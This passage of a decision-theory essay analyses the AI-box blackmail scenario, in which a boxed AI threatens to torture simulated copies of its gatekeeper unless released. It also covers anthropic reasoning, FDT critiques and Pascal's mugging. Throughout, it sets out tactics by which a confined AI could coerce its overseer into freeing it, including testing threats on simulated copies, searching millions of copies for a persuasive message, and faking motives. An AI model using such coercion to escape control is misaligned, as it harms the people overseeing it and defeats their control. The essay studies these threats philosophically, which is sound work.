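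Cooper and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if it is causally best for someone who expects to follow it. Here neither answer on its own is ratifiable. If Dave can leave the matter to chance, with each copy making its own independent draw, there is a policy that is. Let *r* be the probability of refusing. The AI gets out with probability 1 − *r*, and a copy suffers only if the original refused and the copy refuses too. The expected loss is

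(1 − *r*)*C* + *tNH* × *r*².

With *C* at 10, the expected loss is lowest when *r* is 5%, at 9.75, compared with 10 if everyone releases and 100 if everyone refuses. An *r* of 5% is also the only ratifiable policy for an impartial causal Dave who uses SIA. With *C* at 1,000, he refuses.

A gatekeeper might also be a copy that a careful AI made before issuing any threat, to see whether the threat would work on Dave. Cooper and colleagues discuss this possibility in *Newcomb's problem*, where an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. A causal agent normally takes both boxes, since the money is already there or it isn't. But suppose the agent gives equal credence to being the real agent and to being a simulation that the predictor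 runs to make its prediction. Taking only the closed box then has an expected advantage of $499,500 (half of $1 million minus half of $1,000), so a causal agent who takes this possibility seriously takes only the closed box.

The paper also suggests that the agent might identify with the prediction even if the predictor doesn't run a full simulation, on the grounds that anything certain to act just as the agent does should count as a copy. That would make Dave even less sure that he is outside. But it doesn't give him a selfish reason to release the AI. If he is only a test, the AI hasn't threatened to hurt him for refusing. His refusal might even persuade it not to make the threat, which is part of the case for settling one's answer in advance.

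### Copies that suffer whatever they answer

If the replay is exact, a copy can't answer differently from the original. The AI copies Dave only if he refused, so no copy agrees to release it. A Dave who follows evidential decision theory would therefore take releasing the AI as proof that he is outside the simulation. A commenter on Armstrong's story used similar reasoning to build a version of the threat that relies on evidential decision theory alone.

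In this version, the AI says that if Dave refuses to release it, it will simulate several million thinking beings in a conversation like this one and torture them all, whether or not they agree to release it. The beings needn't be copies of Dave, and the commenter suggests Ewoks or smurfs. Dave assumes that he is either the person outside, whom the commenter calls Omega, or one of the simulated beings.

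If Dave refuses, he can be sure that Omega refused, because he is either Omega or a simulated being who exists only because Omega refused. Refusing is therefore evidence that millions of doomed simulated beings exist and that he is almost certainly one of them. If he releases the AI, Omega may have released it too, in which case there are no simulated beings and Dave is safe outside the simulation. So if Dave follows evidential decision theory and wants to avoid torture, he has a reason to release the AI. If he follows causal decision theory and cares only about himself, he refuses, because nothing he says will help him if he is a simulated being.

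The commenter thought this made the threat much more serious, because the AI would no longer need a brain scan or careful observation of its target. It could even threaten a whole civilisation at once. But the argument depends on how Dave divides his credence and on how closely the other beings' choices match his own.

The table compares two cases in which an honest AI would simulate a million beings. In the first, they are exact copies of Dave and answer as he does. In the second, they are unrelated to him, and each person, including the one outside the simulation, independently has an even chance of releasing the AI. For the second case, SSA uses a wide reference class that includes everyone in a conversation like this one.

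| Who the AI would simulate | Assumption | Credence in being simulated if Dave releases | Credence in being simulated if Dave refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | SSA or SIA | 0 | 0.999999 |
| Unrelated beings | SSA, wide class | 0.33 | 0.999998 |
| Unrelated beings | SIA | 0.999998 | 0.999998 |

Under SIA, Dave's answer gives him no evidence about whether he is simulated if the simulated beings are unrelated to him. If one outside gatekeeper releases the AI and another refuses, the refusal creates a million simulated beings, of whom half release and half refuse. Those who release then include one person outside and half a million simulated beings, and the same is true of those who refuse. Dave is probably simulated and doomed whichever answer he gives, so he gains nothing by releasing the AI.

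Under SSA, his answer does matter, because a world with a million extra people gets no extra credence. In the world where the outside gatekeeper releases the AI, that gatekeeper is the only person. Dave may well be that gatekeeper if he releases the AI, but he can't be if he refuses.

The SSA result depends on the wide reference class, which is a weak point of the argument. Dave has human hands and a human childhood, so if the AI says it will simulate smurfs and he trusts it, he knows he isn't one of them. He can still fear for them, but not for himself. The argument works again only if the AI might have invented *him*, perhaps while talking to an outside gatekeeper of another species. If it invents its beings at random, Neal's approach, which uses no reference class, gives nearly the same result as SIA, and Dave again learns almost nothing from his answer.

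Conitzer's Dutch book is another reason for caution about unlike beings. An evidential reasoner might respond by treating his choice as evidence only about people with exactly his information. He could still infer a great deal from releasing the AI if the others were exact copies, but if they were smurfs, releasing it would give him no evidence of what Omega had done. In either case, he could infer that if he refuses, Omega refused, because that follows from how the AI creates the beings and doesn't depend on any resemblance between them.

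The threat is strongest when the doomed beings are exact copies, but even then its strength depends on how likely the AI is to be telling the truth. Suppose Dave is selfish, releasing the AI would mean a loss of 1 for him, torture would mean a loss of 1,000, and the threat has a one in ten thousand chance of being real. If he releases the AI, he knows that he is outside and loses 1. If he refuses, he expects to lose about 0.1 under SSA and about 990 under SIA. If Dave follows evidential decision theory, he therefore refuses under SSA and gives in under SIA.

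The dispute over whether Dave should reason evidentially here is the same as the old one over Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist can point out that almost everyone in Dave's position is tortured if the gatekeeper outside the simulation refuses to release the AI, and nobody is tortured if he releases it. A causal decision theorist can reply that none of the people tortured could have avoided it by answering differently, because only the outside gatekeeper's answer had any effect, and refusing never hurt him.

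The commenter made this reply more persuasive with another example. Suppose you have a machine that will simulate a huge number of people in your position if you press a button, and a window will appear in the air in front of each simulated person five minutes after they decide. If pressing the button means that you were probably simulated all along, you should press it and expect to see the window. Nearly everyone who presses it does see the window, but the person outside who started the machine never does, and pressing the button didn't move anyone into a simulation. Dave is in a similar position if he follows evidential decision theory and releases the AI to avoid being a doomed copy. Releasing it gives him evidence that he was never a copy, but if he wasn't, he has let the real AI out.

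## Does it help to settle in advance how to answer such threats?

So far Dave has worked out his answer after reading the threat. Yudkowsky, replying to Armstrong's story, said he had chosen his answer long before. He wrote that he always presses the reset button in situations like this, and so he will never find himself in one.

Yudkowsky's plan to reset the AI relies on the AI foreseeing that he will do it. An AI that knows him well enough to simulate him also knows that he will reset it, so it gains nothing by threatening him. He added a note to clarify this because the plan can be misread as a way to shut the AI down before it hurts anyone. Wei Dai had pointed out that the AI could have tortured the copies before it spoke.

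### Why an accurate copy gives the answer away

To make Dave doubt that he is outside the box, the AI has to be able to make a copy of him that notices nothing wrong. If it can do that, it can also test the threat on one such copy before threatening Dave. The copy has all of Dave's memories, including any resolution he has made, and reasons exactly as he would, so it does what Dave would do unless the decision depends on chance. If the copy reaches for the reset button, the AI learns that threatening the real Dave would get it switched off, and it does better not to threaten him.

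More accurate copying makes Dave less sure whether he is the original or a simulation, but it also makes this test more reliable. The test doesn't protect a gatekeeper who would give in, because his copy would give in too.

The argument has a gap, because a copy only has to feel like Dave from the inside to make him doubt that he is the original, but it has to decide as he does to forecast his answer. An AI might invent a gatekeeper with plausible memories and a weaker will. Dave can't rule out being such an invention, yet the AI would learn little about the real Dave from watching it.

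It also matters that Yudkowsky resets the AI instead of just saying no. The AI loses nothing from a plain refusal, so the threat is worth trying if there is any chance that Dave will give in. Suppose Dave releases the AI with probability *s* and otherwise resets it, and the AI gains *G* from release and loses *L* from a reset. The threat is then worth making when *sG* > (1 − *s*)*L*. If *G* is a thousand times *L*, the AI should threaten anyone with more than about one chance in a thousand of giving in. A reset would barely deter an AI that expects its makers to delete it soon anyway, because it has almost nothing to lose.

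### When refusing is the better policy

An updateless Dave compares policies from before any threat. Let *p* be the chance that the AI threatens him if his policy is to comply, and *e* the chance that it threatens him if his policy is to refuse. Suppose that he cares about everyone equally, that his copies follow the same policy as he does, and that the AI carries out its threats. If he is a complier, he expects a loss of *p* × *C*. If he is a refuser, he expects a loss of *e* × *N* × *H*. Refusing is better when

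*e* × *NH* < *p* × *C*.

Suppose the total harm to the copies, *NH*, is 1,000,000 units, releasing the AI would do 10,000 units of harm, and the AI has a 50% chance of threatening someone who would comply.

| Chance of a threat if he refuses (*e*) | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from complying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Refuse |
| 0.005 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Equal |
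| 0.01 | 10,000 | 5,000 | Comply |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 5,000 | Comply |

So an updateless gatekeeper doesn't always refuse. Here the copies' suffering is a hundred times as bad as releasing the AI, so refusing is the better policy only if it makes threats more than a hundred times rarer. A reputation for stubbornness that halves the number of threats is far from enough.

In the last row, Dave's policy doesn't affect whether the AI threatens him. The condition then reduces to *NH* < *C*, the same test he would use after receiving a threat he knew to be real. If some threats are bluffs, the left side is multiplied by the fraction that are real. With *e* at 0.01 and one threat in ten real, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000, and refusing is again the better policy.

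### Threats that a refusal doesn't prevent

Other readers of Armstrong's story suggested several ways for *e* to stay high.

The AI might have already committed itself to threatening every gatekeeper, whatever they have resolved, and to hurting the copies of anyone who refuses. Dave's resolution would then not prevent the threat or the harm. The copies would suffer and he would reset the AI, which is worse for both sides than no threat. One commenter concluded that the advantage goes to whoever commits first, or makes the commitment known first. By that reasoning, anyone who expects to blackmail people should announce now that they will ignore all resolutions against blackmail.

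But an AI's commitment can influence Dave only if he believes in it, and he would be better off if the AI couldn't make one, so he has no apparent reason to study the proof. Somebody objected that the AI might also have committed itself to punishing gatekeepers who won't look. Somebody else replied that Dave would have to learn of this second commitment too, and that nobody had explained why he would come to believe in it instead of its opposite. This seems a real advantage for a human gatekeeper, who probably couldn't follow the proof anyway.

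An AI that predicts badly may threaten Dave because it mistakes him for someone who gives in. Often such an AI will also be too weak to make copies, so its threats are bluffs. The danger comes from an AI that can create people who suffer but can't tell how Dave decides, which might happen if it modelled him on records from before he made his resolution.

Deciding in advance to refuse can also fail if the AI predicts Dave very well. A commenter pointed out that an AI able to run millions of copies of Dave could find out by trial and error what to say to him. If one message in a hundred thousand would break his resolve, an AI that tries a million messages on his copies should find about ten that work, and it needs to send him only one. Dave would then comply despite his earlier decision, so that decision protects him only if it holds against the most persuasive message the AI can find.

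Another suggestion was that the AI could simulate people who resemble Dave in most ways but *don't* press reset. If Dave is sure he will press it, he needn't fear being one of them, though he may still care what happens to them. The AI can create them without an accurate model of him, so its ability to hurt them isn't evidence that it predicted his refusal.

The last case begins with harm that was never meant as a threat. An AI creates a billion beings and tortures them because it enjoys it, then offers to stop for good in exchange for something. Dave's policy didn't cause the torture and couldn't have prevented it, so *e* equals *p*, and paying may be worth it. Yudkowsky thought the right rule was obviously to ignore blackmail and accept trades that benefit both sides, but he wasn't sure how to derive it. One way to draw the line is to ask whether the AI would have started the torture if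 it had been certain that Dave would refuse. The trouble is that an AI that knows Dave uses this test has a reason to fake enjoyment. (If the price is its own release, letting out an AI that really does enjoy torture is unlikely to be a good trade.)

### Should Dave keep to the policy once the threat is real?

Suppose *e* is 0.001, so refusing was the better policy, but the AI threatens Dave even though he is a refuser. He knows the threat is real. He will lose 10,000 if he releases the AI and 1,000,000 if he refuses.

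Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend refusing to give in to similar threats. An agent who follows this theory (FDT) treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results everywhere the function is computed, including in a copy of her or an accurate predictor. In their *Mechanical Blackmail* case, a program will publish a secret and cost the victim $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000 within a day. The blackmailer can't stop the program once it is running, and publication would harm her too, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Causal and evidential reasoners both pay because the program is already running, so the blackmailer can safely target them. The FDT agent would refuse, so a blackmailer who predicts her perfectly doesn't start the program.

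By the policy condition, refusing is better only if the blackmailer's predictions are nearly perfect, meaning right more than about 99.9% of the time. If she is right only 99% of the time, she threatens 99% of those who would pay and 1% of those who wouldn't, so a refuser expects to lose $10,000 and a payer $990.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a trap for evidential reasoners, *XOR Blackmail*, which is easy to adapt to Dave. An honest AI, which may already be torturing copies for reasons of its own, sends him a message only if either it is torturing nobody and he will release it, or it is torturing copies and he will refuse. If Dave is an evidential reasoner, he releases the AI, because releasing it would be evidence that no copies are being tortured. But his answer has no effect on whether any are. Causal and FDT reasoners both refuse.

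The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT's advice to refuse ordinary blackmail is insane. In his example, the victim can avoid ruin by paying one dollar to a blackmailer who is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim will never be in such a situation again. If the victim were the kind of person who refuses, he probably wouldn't be in this situation, but Schwarz asks how that is relevant when he is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

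Schwarz's example may not divide the two sides as sharply as he intends. If ruin is a million times as bad as losing a dollar, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million times. If the blackmailer is excellent but errs more often than that, an updateless victim pays too. But Schwarz's question still applies to any case in which refusing is the better policy, including Dave's.

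Schwarz suggests that changing what someone wants can also make him refuse. A causal reasoner who is proud enough to prefer ruining both himself and the blackmailer to giving in will refuse, and blackmailers who know this will avoid him. This works well when the threat is to reveal an embarrassing secret. But in Dave's case, an impartial man would have to count giving in as a loss of more than 990,000, almost as bad as the torture of all his copies, and few people would want a gatekeeper with those values.

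William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), strengthens the objection with a case called *Bomb*. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one holds a live bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you to see which you would take, and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note saying that she predicted you would take the right box. Under FDT, you take the left box and burn, because if your procedure led you to take it, there would almost certainly have been no bomb. MacAskill thinks that a person who is certain of each option's outcome should take the better one. By that reasoning, Dave should release the AI once he is certain about the threat.

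MacAskill would assess dispositions separately from acts. On this view, Dave may have been right to become someone who refuses, even though refusing is the wrong act now that the threat has come. Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, replied to MacAskill that a decision problem should include how people come to face it. The person who takes the left box does better by the probabilities that held before the prediction, since he nearly always finds it empty and saves $100.

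Both sides can therefore agree on what Dave should have resolved beforehand. They disagree about whether he should still give any weight to his earlier probabilities. He can't avoid the question by resolving to refuse while privately planning to reconsider, because his copy would reconsider too, and the AI would see it do so.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), a post on the forum where much of this debate takes place, suggests that a gatekeeper treat refusing the threat as a matter of loyalty to his past self. Everyone agrees that it helps to bind yourself in advance against a blackmailer who can predict you. The post concludes that you should commit now, once, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A gatekeeper who has done this refuses because he has made himself someone who does, even if he doesn't believe that refusing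 is rational when the threat comes. The post admits that whether a person could keep such a commitment with his life at stake is an empirical question.

### Might Dave be the prediction?

Schwarz's objection assumes that the person deciding has already received the threat. If Dave is a test copy, the real Dave hasn't yet received one, and the copy's answer may determine whether he ever does.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that only a predictor who simulates a person's thoughts could be nearly perfect in Newcomb's problem. Like Cooper and colleagues, he concludes that a causal reasoner who may be the simulation should take one box. If the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns instead, he thinks the reasoner should take both boxes.

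This argument helps a gatekeeper less than it helps someone choosing boxes. Suppose the AI runs one test copy before deciding whether to threaten Dave, and waits until the original refuses before creating any copies to hurt. If Dave expects people like him to comply, he gives equal credence to being the test and to being the original. If he is the test, refusing spares the original a loss of 10,000. If he is the original, refusing increases his loss by 990,000. Dave therefore complies if he follows causal decision theory. In Newcomb's problem the stakes are reversed, because the simulation's choice determines whether the real person can get the million dollars, while the real person's second box holds only a thousand.

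Now suppose Dave expects people like him to refuse. The AI will see the test copy refuse and leave the original alone, so anyone reading the threat must be the test copy. If he complied, the AI would go on to threaten the original, who would refuse, and the copies would suffer. So he refuses. Whether Dave expects compliance or refusal, the expectation gives him a reason to act the same way. The possibility that he is the test copy gives a committed refuser a causal reason to keep refusing, but it doesn't turn a complier into a refuser.

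An AI could also predict Dave's choice without simulating him. MacAskill points out that someone might predict choices in Newcomb's problem just from knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Similarly, the AI might know only that gatekeepers over fifty usually refuse. Making that prediction doesn't involve computing Dave's decision function, so under the most natural reading of FDT, he should treat the link between the prediction and his choice as a mere correlation and reason causally. He may then have no reason to refuse, even if he follows FDT.

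Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they can't fully explain what it means to suppose that a function gives an output it doesn't give. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critique from June 2026, argues that the theory is too underspecified to give real recommendations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gets some of the same behaviour without such suppositions. Its agents treat the universe, including themselves, as a program, but are unsure which one. They take their own acts as evidence of what similar agents do, so they can cooperate with copies of themselves. Reasoning this way would give Dave a reason to expect his copies to answer as he does. But these agents base their predictions on what they have already observed, and Dave has already observed the threat, so this reasoning wouldn't by itself give him a reason to refuse.

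### A policy that looks wrong from inside the room

In Yudkowsky's problem *Outlawing Anthropics*, you also reverse a decision you made beforehand, though no one threatens you. An unknown digit of pi serves as a fair coin. If it comes up heads, eighteen copies of you wake in green rooms and two in red. If it comes up tails, the numbers are swapped. The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether he should give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red one. He does so only if they all say yes. You care about all your copies equally.

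The deal's total payoff is 18 − 6 = $12 on heads and 2 − 54 = −$52 on tails. Before the experiment the two are equally likely, so the expected value is −$20 and you want everyone to refuse. Then you wake in a green room. If you take this as evidence for heads, your credence in heads rises to 90% and the deal is now worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = $5.60, so you and every other copy in a green room accept.

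The same reversal happens without altruism or copies, so neither is the cause. Yudkowsky gets it with an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips. A commenter replaced the copies with twenty people who each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either eighteen green marbles and two red, or two green and eighteen red. Anyone who draws green should clearly be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green, and the reversal still happens.

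*Outlawing anthropics dissolving the dilemma* argues that someone who cares about the total for all her copies learns nothing about the coin by waking in a green room, so her credence stays at one half. This fits the self-sampling assumption with a narrow reference class, but it doesn't resolve the case of the people with marbles. A suggestion that Yudkowsky attributes to Bostrom covers both cases. Each person in a green room takes only her share of responsibility for the joint decision, which is one eighteenth on heads and one half on tails. The deal is then worth 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −$2, so she refuses.

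Without that correction, she counts the other people in green rooms twice, just as Dave counts his copies twice if he uses evidential decision theory with the self-indication assumption. The later report *Anthropic decision theory* describes Armstrong's theory as the anthropic version of updateless and functional decision theory. Under this theory, she keeps the coin's odds even and accounts for the other people in green rooms only by treating their choices as linked to hers, so the answer is again −$20.

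*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* disputes the idea that bad bets discredit the beliefs behind them. It argues that the case for the self-indication assumption, or for a wide reference class, doesn't depend on how well either works with evidential decision theory. A comment on the post raises a practical difficulty for anyone who keeps updating this way. If you foresee that your future self will act against your present preferences, and you can't yet say exactly what it should do, you have a reason to make yourself updateless now.

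Better counting removes the conflict in the green room, where nobody's answer affects whether the experimenter makes the offer, but it doesn't remove Dave's conflict. If he is certain that the threat is real and counts every copy exactly once, he still expects to lose 10,000 by releasing the AI and 1,000,000 by refusing. The only reason to refuse is that people who refuse receive fewer threats, and he has already received one.

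## Does threatening more simulated people make the threat stronger?

A threatener doesn't need copies to put pressure on someone who cares about strangers. If Mara cares about everyone equally, she complies when *tNH* > *C*, whoever the *N* simulated people are, and the formula sets no limit on the *N* that the senders can claim. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a billion that the threat is real, and giving in would be as bad as one death. She then complies if the senders threaten to kill more than a billion simulated people.

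The stranger in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's mugging* takes this to an extreme. He demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, a number far too long to write out. Yudkowsky would sooner have questioned his own grasp of rationality than paid, but he couldn't find the mistake in the calculation that favored paying. He worried that an AI built to follow such calculations would sacrifice the Earth because of a joke.

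Bostrom retold the story in 2009 as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return twice its value the next day. When Pascal doesn't believe him, the mugger points out that if there is even one chance in a thousand that he is honest, a 2,000-fold return would make the deal worthwhile, and that for any probability above zero, some finite reward is large enough. He gets the wallet by promising a thousand quadrillion happy days of life. The arithmetic is the same as in Yudkowsky's version, although Bostrom's mugger offers a reward instead of making a threat.

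### How the number outgrows its probability

Pascal could reply that the larger the promise, the less likely it is to be true. Whether this reply works depends on how fast the probability falls. On a standard account of ideal reasoning, the prior probability of a hypothesis depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the probability. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe has a prior probability of about one in a million.

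This prior penalises long programs, but not programs that take a long time to run or use a lot of memory. A short program can therefore describe an enormous world. For example, the mugger's number is huge but can be written briefly with arrows. A single arrow means raising to a power, so 2↑4 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Two arrows mean a tower of powers, so 2↑↑4 is 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, which is 65,536, and 2↑↑5 has almost 20,000 digits. With threes, 3↑↑3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many threes. The mugger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, has one more arrow.

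Suppose the mugger's whole story, including the number, takes 1,050 bits to describe. Its prior probability is then about 1 in 10³¹⁶. The expected number of deaths is negligible if he threatens a googol people (10¹⁰⁰), but if he threatens 3↑↑↑3 people, dividing by 10³¹⁶ makes no noticeable difference. An extra arrow adds a few bits to the description, which might make the story a thousand times less likely, but it multiplies the number of victims by far more than that.

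For this reason, Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's mugger offers too little. He would give less than one chance in 10¹⁸ that a random person has such powers, so a thousand quadrillion days wouldn't persuade him. The problem arises with much larger numbers, like a *googolplex*, which is 1 followed by a googol zeros. A low prior probability could offset a googolplex only if the mugger's story took more than a googol bits to describe.

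Mara's probabilities must add up to one, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit, so she can't give every possible *N* a probability of at least 1/*N*. This doesn't solve her problem, because the few numbers with short descriptions can still have probabilities that high, and those are the numbers a mugger would choose.

The problem also arises without a mugger. An agent with this prior has to consider every describable way its acts might affect vast numbers of people. It can still make predictions, because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above one. But a hypothesis can put any number of lives at stake, so as the agent considers longer hypotheses, the stakes can grow faster than the probabilities shrink. The sum that defines an act's expected value then does not converge.

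### Hanson's leverage penalty

Two days after Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested in a comment that the number of people who get hurt should correlate only weakly with what any random person claims to be able to affect. Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) and called it a *leverage penalty*.

Imagine a world in which one person has *N* others at her mercy. It contains *N* + 1 people, and only one of them has this power. If you know that you live there but not who you are, your chance of being that person is 1 / (*N* + 1), and otherwise you are one of the potential victims. If *t* is the probability that such a world is real, the probability that it is real *and* that you hold the power is *t* / (*N* + 1). The expected harm from refusing is then

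*t* / (*N* + 1) × *N* × *H*,

which is always slightly less than *tH*. The number of victims cancels out.

Let *t* be one in ten thousand, and let *H* be one death.

| People threatened | Expected deaths without the penalty | Probability of holding the power, with the penalty | Expected deaths with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001 |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 0.0001 |

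The argument still holds if several people share the power. Yudkowsky allows for up to ten people being jointly responsible for somebody's fate, and up to ten occasions on which they can decide it. A random person's chance of being in such a position is then at most about 100/*N*, so *N* still cancels.

A prior also needs the penalty for long descriptions. With the leverage penalty alone, threats to a googolplex people, to a googolplex and one, and to every larger number would each add the same small amount to the expected harm, so the total would still be infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the two penalties.

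### Which assumptions produce the penalty?

The derivation uses the self-sampling assumption with a wide reference class, treating Mara as a random member of a world that includes the victims. The narrow class contains only people in Mara's present state of mind, and there is one such person whether the threat is real or a bluff. Her chance of being that person is the same in both cases, so the penalty disappears.

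The self-indication assumption (SIA) also removes this penalty. It gives the world with *N* + 1 people *N* + 1 times as much weight, which exactly cancels Mara's 1 / (*N* + 1) chance of being the one person with the power. Her credence in the threat stays at *t*, and the expected harm grows with *N* again, so someone who accepts SIA needs another reason to refuse the mugger.

Even with a wide class, the penalty is weaker than the first calculation suggests, because Mara would also be unusual if the threat were a bluff. Suppose there are eight billion ordinary people, and exactly one of them receives a message like hers, whether or not the threat is real. Her chance of being the recipient was one in eight billion if the threat is a bluff, and one in eight billion plus *N* if it is real. Only the ratio of those two chances counts against the threat.

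| Assumption | Expected deaths, 1 million threatened | Expected deaths, 1 trillion threatened | Limit as *N* grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, wide class | 100 | 794,000 | 800,000 |
| SSA, narrow class | 100 | 100 million | None |
| SIA | 100 | 100 million | None |

A million simulated strangers barely add to a population of eight billion, so threatening them carries almost no penalty. The penalty matters once the simulated people outnumber everyone else. The limit also depends on how common such bluffs are. If a million people receive false messages like Mara's, reading one is much weaker evidence, and the limit falls from 800,000 deaths to 0.8.

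The wide reference class therefore limits the pressure from threats against simulated strangers, but it lets a claim of many copies convince Mara that she is one of them. The narrow class limits her doubt about whether she is a copy, but not the pressure from threats against strangers.

### Belief after overwhelming evidence

In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The target refuses, saying that his chance of being able to help so many people is about one in a googolplex. He still refuses after the mugger tears open the sky and people in the next street scream at the sight.

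He is right by his own standards. To overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, he would need more than a googol bits of evidence, and his eyes send his brain about a megabit a second. He will always prefer the explanation that his neurons rearranged themselves by chance and produced a false experience, because the probability of that is higher than one in a googolplex. A few days later, a colleague shows him simple equations that account perfectly for dark energy. He rejects these too, because if they were true, humanity's descendants could create a googolplex people, and people alive today could prevent it.

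The penalty doesn't have this effect at more familiar scales. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could one day support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is roughly 1 in 10⁶⁸, but about 226 bits of evidence would overcome that, and a person gets that much by looking around the room. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the philosopher Dylan Balfour describes a mugger who appeals to humanity's long-term future instead of magic. Ordinary evidence that one is an early human would largely overcome the penalty on this mugger's claim.

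For the larger numbers, Yudkowsky first points out that the target can change what he does without coming to believe the mugger. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the target's probability that the mugger is honest rises from one in a googolplex to a billion in a googolplex. With a googolplex lives at stake, paying saves an expected billion lives, so he should pay. The target responds in proportion to the evidence, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Yudkowsky found this reasoning "overly clever", and it is odd to pay while insisting that the money is almost certainly wasted.

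He prefers to reconsider the prior, because people have limited computing power and can be wrong about what their own assumptions imply. Someone who gave a claim one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ and then saw evidence that favoured it by ten billion to one should suspect that their original estimate was a mistake, rather than settle on one chance in 10⁹⁰.

The mugger has a good reply, which is that if the target would think the offer as likely as not after seeing evidence that favours it by ten billion to one, then by Bayes' theorem he should already give it about one chance in ten billion. That is more than enough to justify accepting when a googolplex lives are at stake. Yudkowsky admits that refusing is incoherent but thinks this is acceptable, because only real evidence, not an imagined miracle, can show him that he reasoned badly. This is sensible advice for a person being mugged, but it is much harder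 to turn into a rule for an AI, and Yudkowsky ended up describing the problem as wide open.

### Threats that get around the penalty

The derivation counts people, so a mugger might threaten something else. If Mara cared about paperclips, he could threaten to destroy a googolplex of them. She could never have found herself being a paperclip, so it no longer follows that she had only a one-in-a-googolplex chance of being in charge. Yudkowsky suggests counting the parts of a world's network of causes and effects instead of its people. Very few parts of any finite network can have a unique influence on a googolplex of others.

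This covers paperclips, but it is less clear why Mara should regard herself as a random piece of a causal network. Yudkowsky offers a picture in which the penalty would be correct. In it, every describable universe exists and has a fixed share of reality, with smaller shares for universes that take longer to describe. Each universe's share is divided among its parts, so in a universe with a googolplex parts, each part is barely real. He calls what is being shared "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name to mark his confusion about it.

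The mugger could also threaten to torture one person for a googolplex years. Mara can then count moments of experience instead of people. Because nearly all the moments in that world belong to the victim, hardly any belong to someone deciding whether to pay, and the penalty applies as before. *Tactics against antipascal mugging* describes a harder case, in which one person suffers with enormous *intensity*. Greater intensity doesn't add moments, so it doesn't increase the penalty. To resist this threat, Mara has to deny that a moment of pain could be so bad, which means putting a limit on *H*.

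A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* tried to make the target's position ordinary by imagining a mugger who runs a huge series of simulated civilisations and makes the same offer to a few people in each. Anyone who pays him five dollars prevents a speck of dust from entering one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion receives the offer, so the penalty is only a factor of a billion, but each refusal still causes a googolplex specks.

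Hanson's reasoning provides an answer, because it also limits how often other people can decide somebody's fate. Each simulation would have to receive a speck from every refusal in the googolplex simulations before it. Suppose each simulation contains a billion people, who each live for eighty years and can get at most one speck a second. Each person can then get about 2.5 billion specks in a lifetime, and the people in one simulation can get 2.5 billion billion between them. A refusal therefore can't affect more than about that many later simulations, and the penalty of one in a billion brings the expected harm back down to one lifetime of specks. More generally, the average harm people cause one another can't exceed the average harm they suffer. The mugger can get around this only if one victim can suffer without limit, as with intense pain.

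Bystanders who overhear the mugger should be about as doubtful as Mara, even though he hasn't offered them any power over a googolplex lives. In a world with a googolplex people, hardly anyone stands near a person with that much power, so being within earshot of such a person is almost as improbable as being that person. If the bystanders were free to believe him, Mara would have to disbelieve something that everyone around her could see was true, which would be absurd.

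### Is it legitimate to choose a prior this way?

A more basic complaint is that the leverage penalty changes Mara's beliefs to avoid an unwelcome decision. Probabilities are supposed to describe the world. If she calculates that she should do something absurd, it seems more honest to reconsider her utilities, which express what she wants, or her rule for choosing than to declare that the mugger must be lying.

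A defender of Hanson's penalty can compare it with the preference for simple hypotheses. Someone who starts by giving equal probability to every possible sequence of a hundred coin tosses will, after seeing 99 heads, still think tails is as likely as heads on the last toss. To learn from experience, she has to start by favouring some patterns over others, and she can't justify that from experience without arguing in a circle. If its usefulness can justify this starting assumption, perhaps the penalty can be justified the same way. The comparison is fair up to a point, but many different penalties would stop the mugger, just as many different starting assumptions would make learning possible, so usefulness alone gives no reason to choose Hanson's penalty over the others.

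Even without any penalty, Mara might refuse because a policy of paying anyone who names a large enough number would attract liars. This reason disappears once the mugger has torn open the sky, since no ordinary swindler can do that and the display must be worth more than five dollars. So she can refuse the bare claim but pay after the miracle, as most people feel they would.

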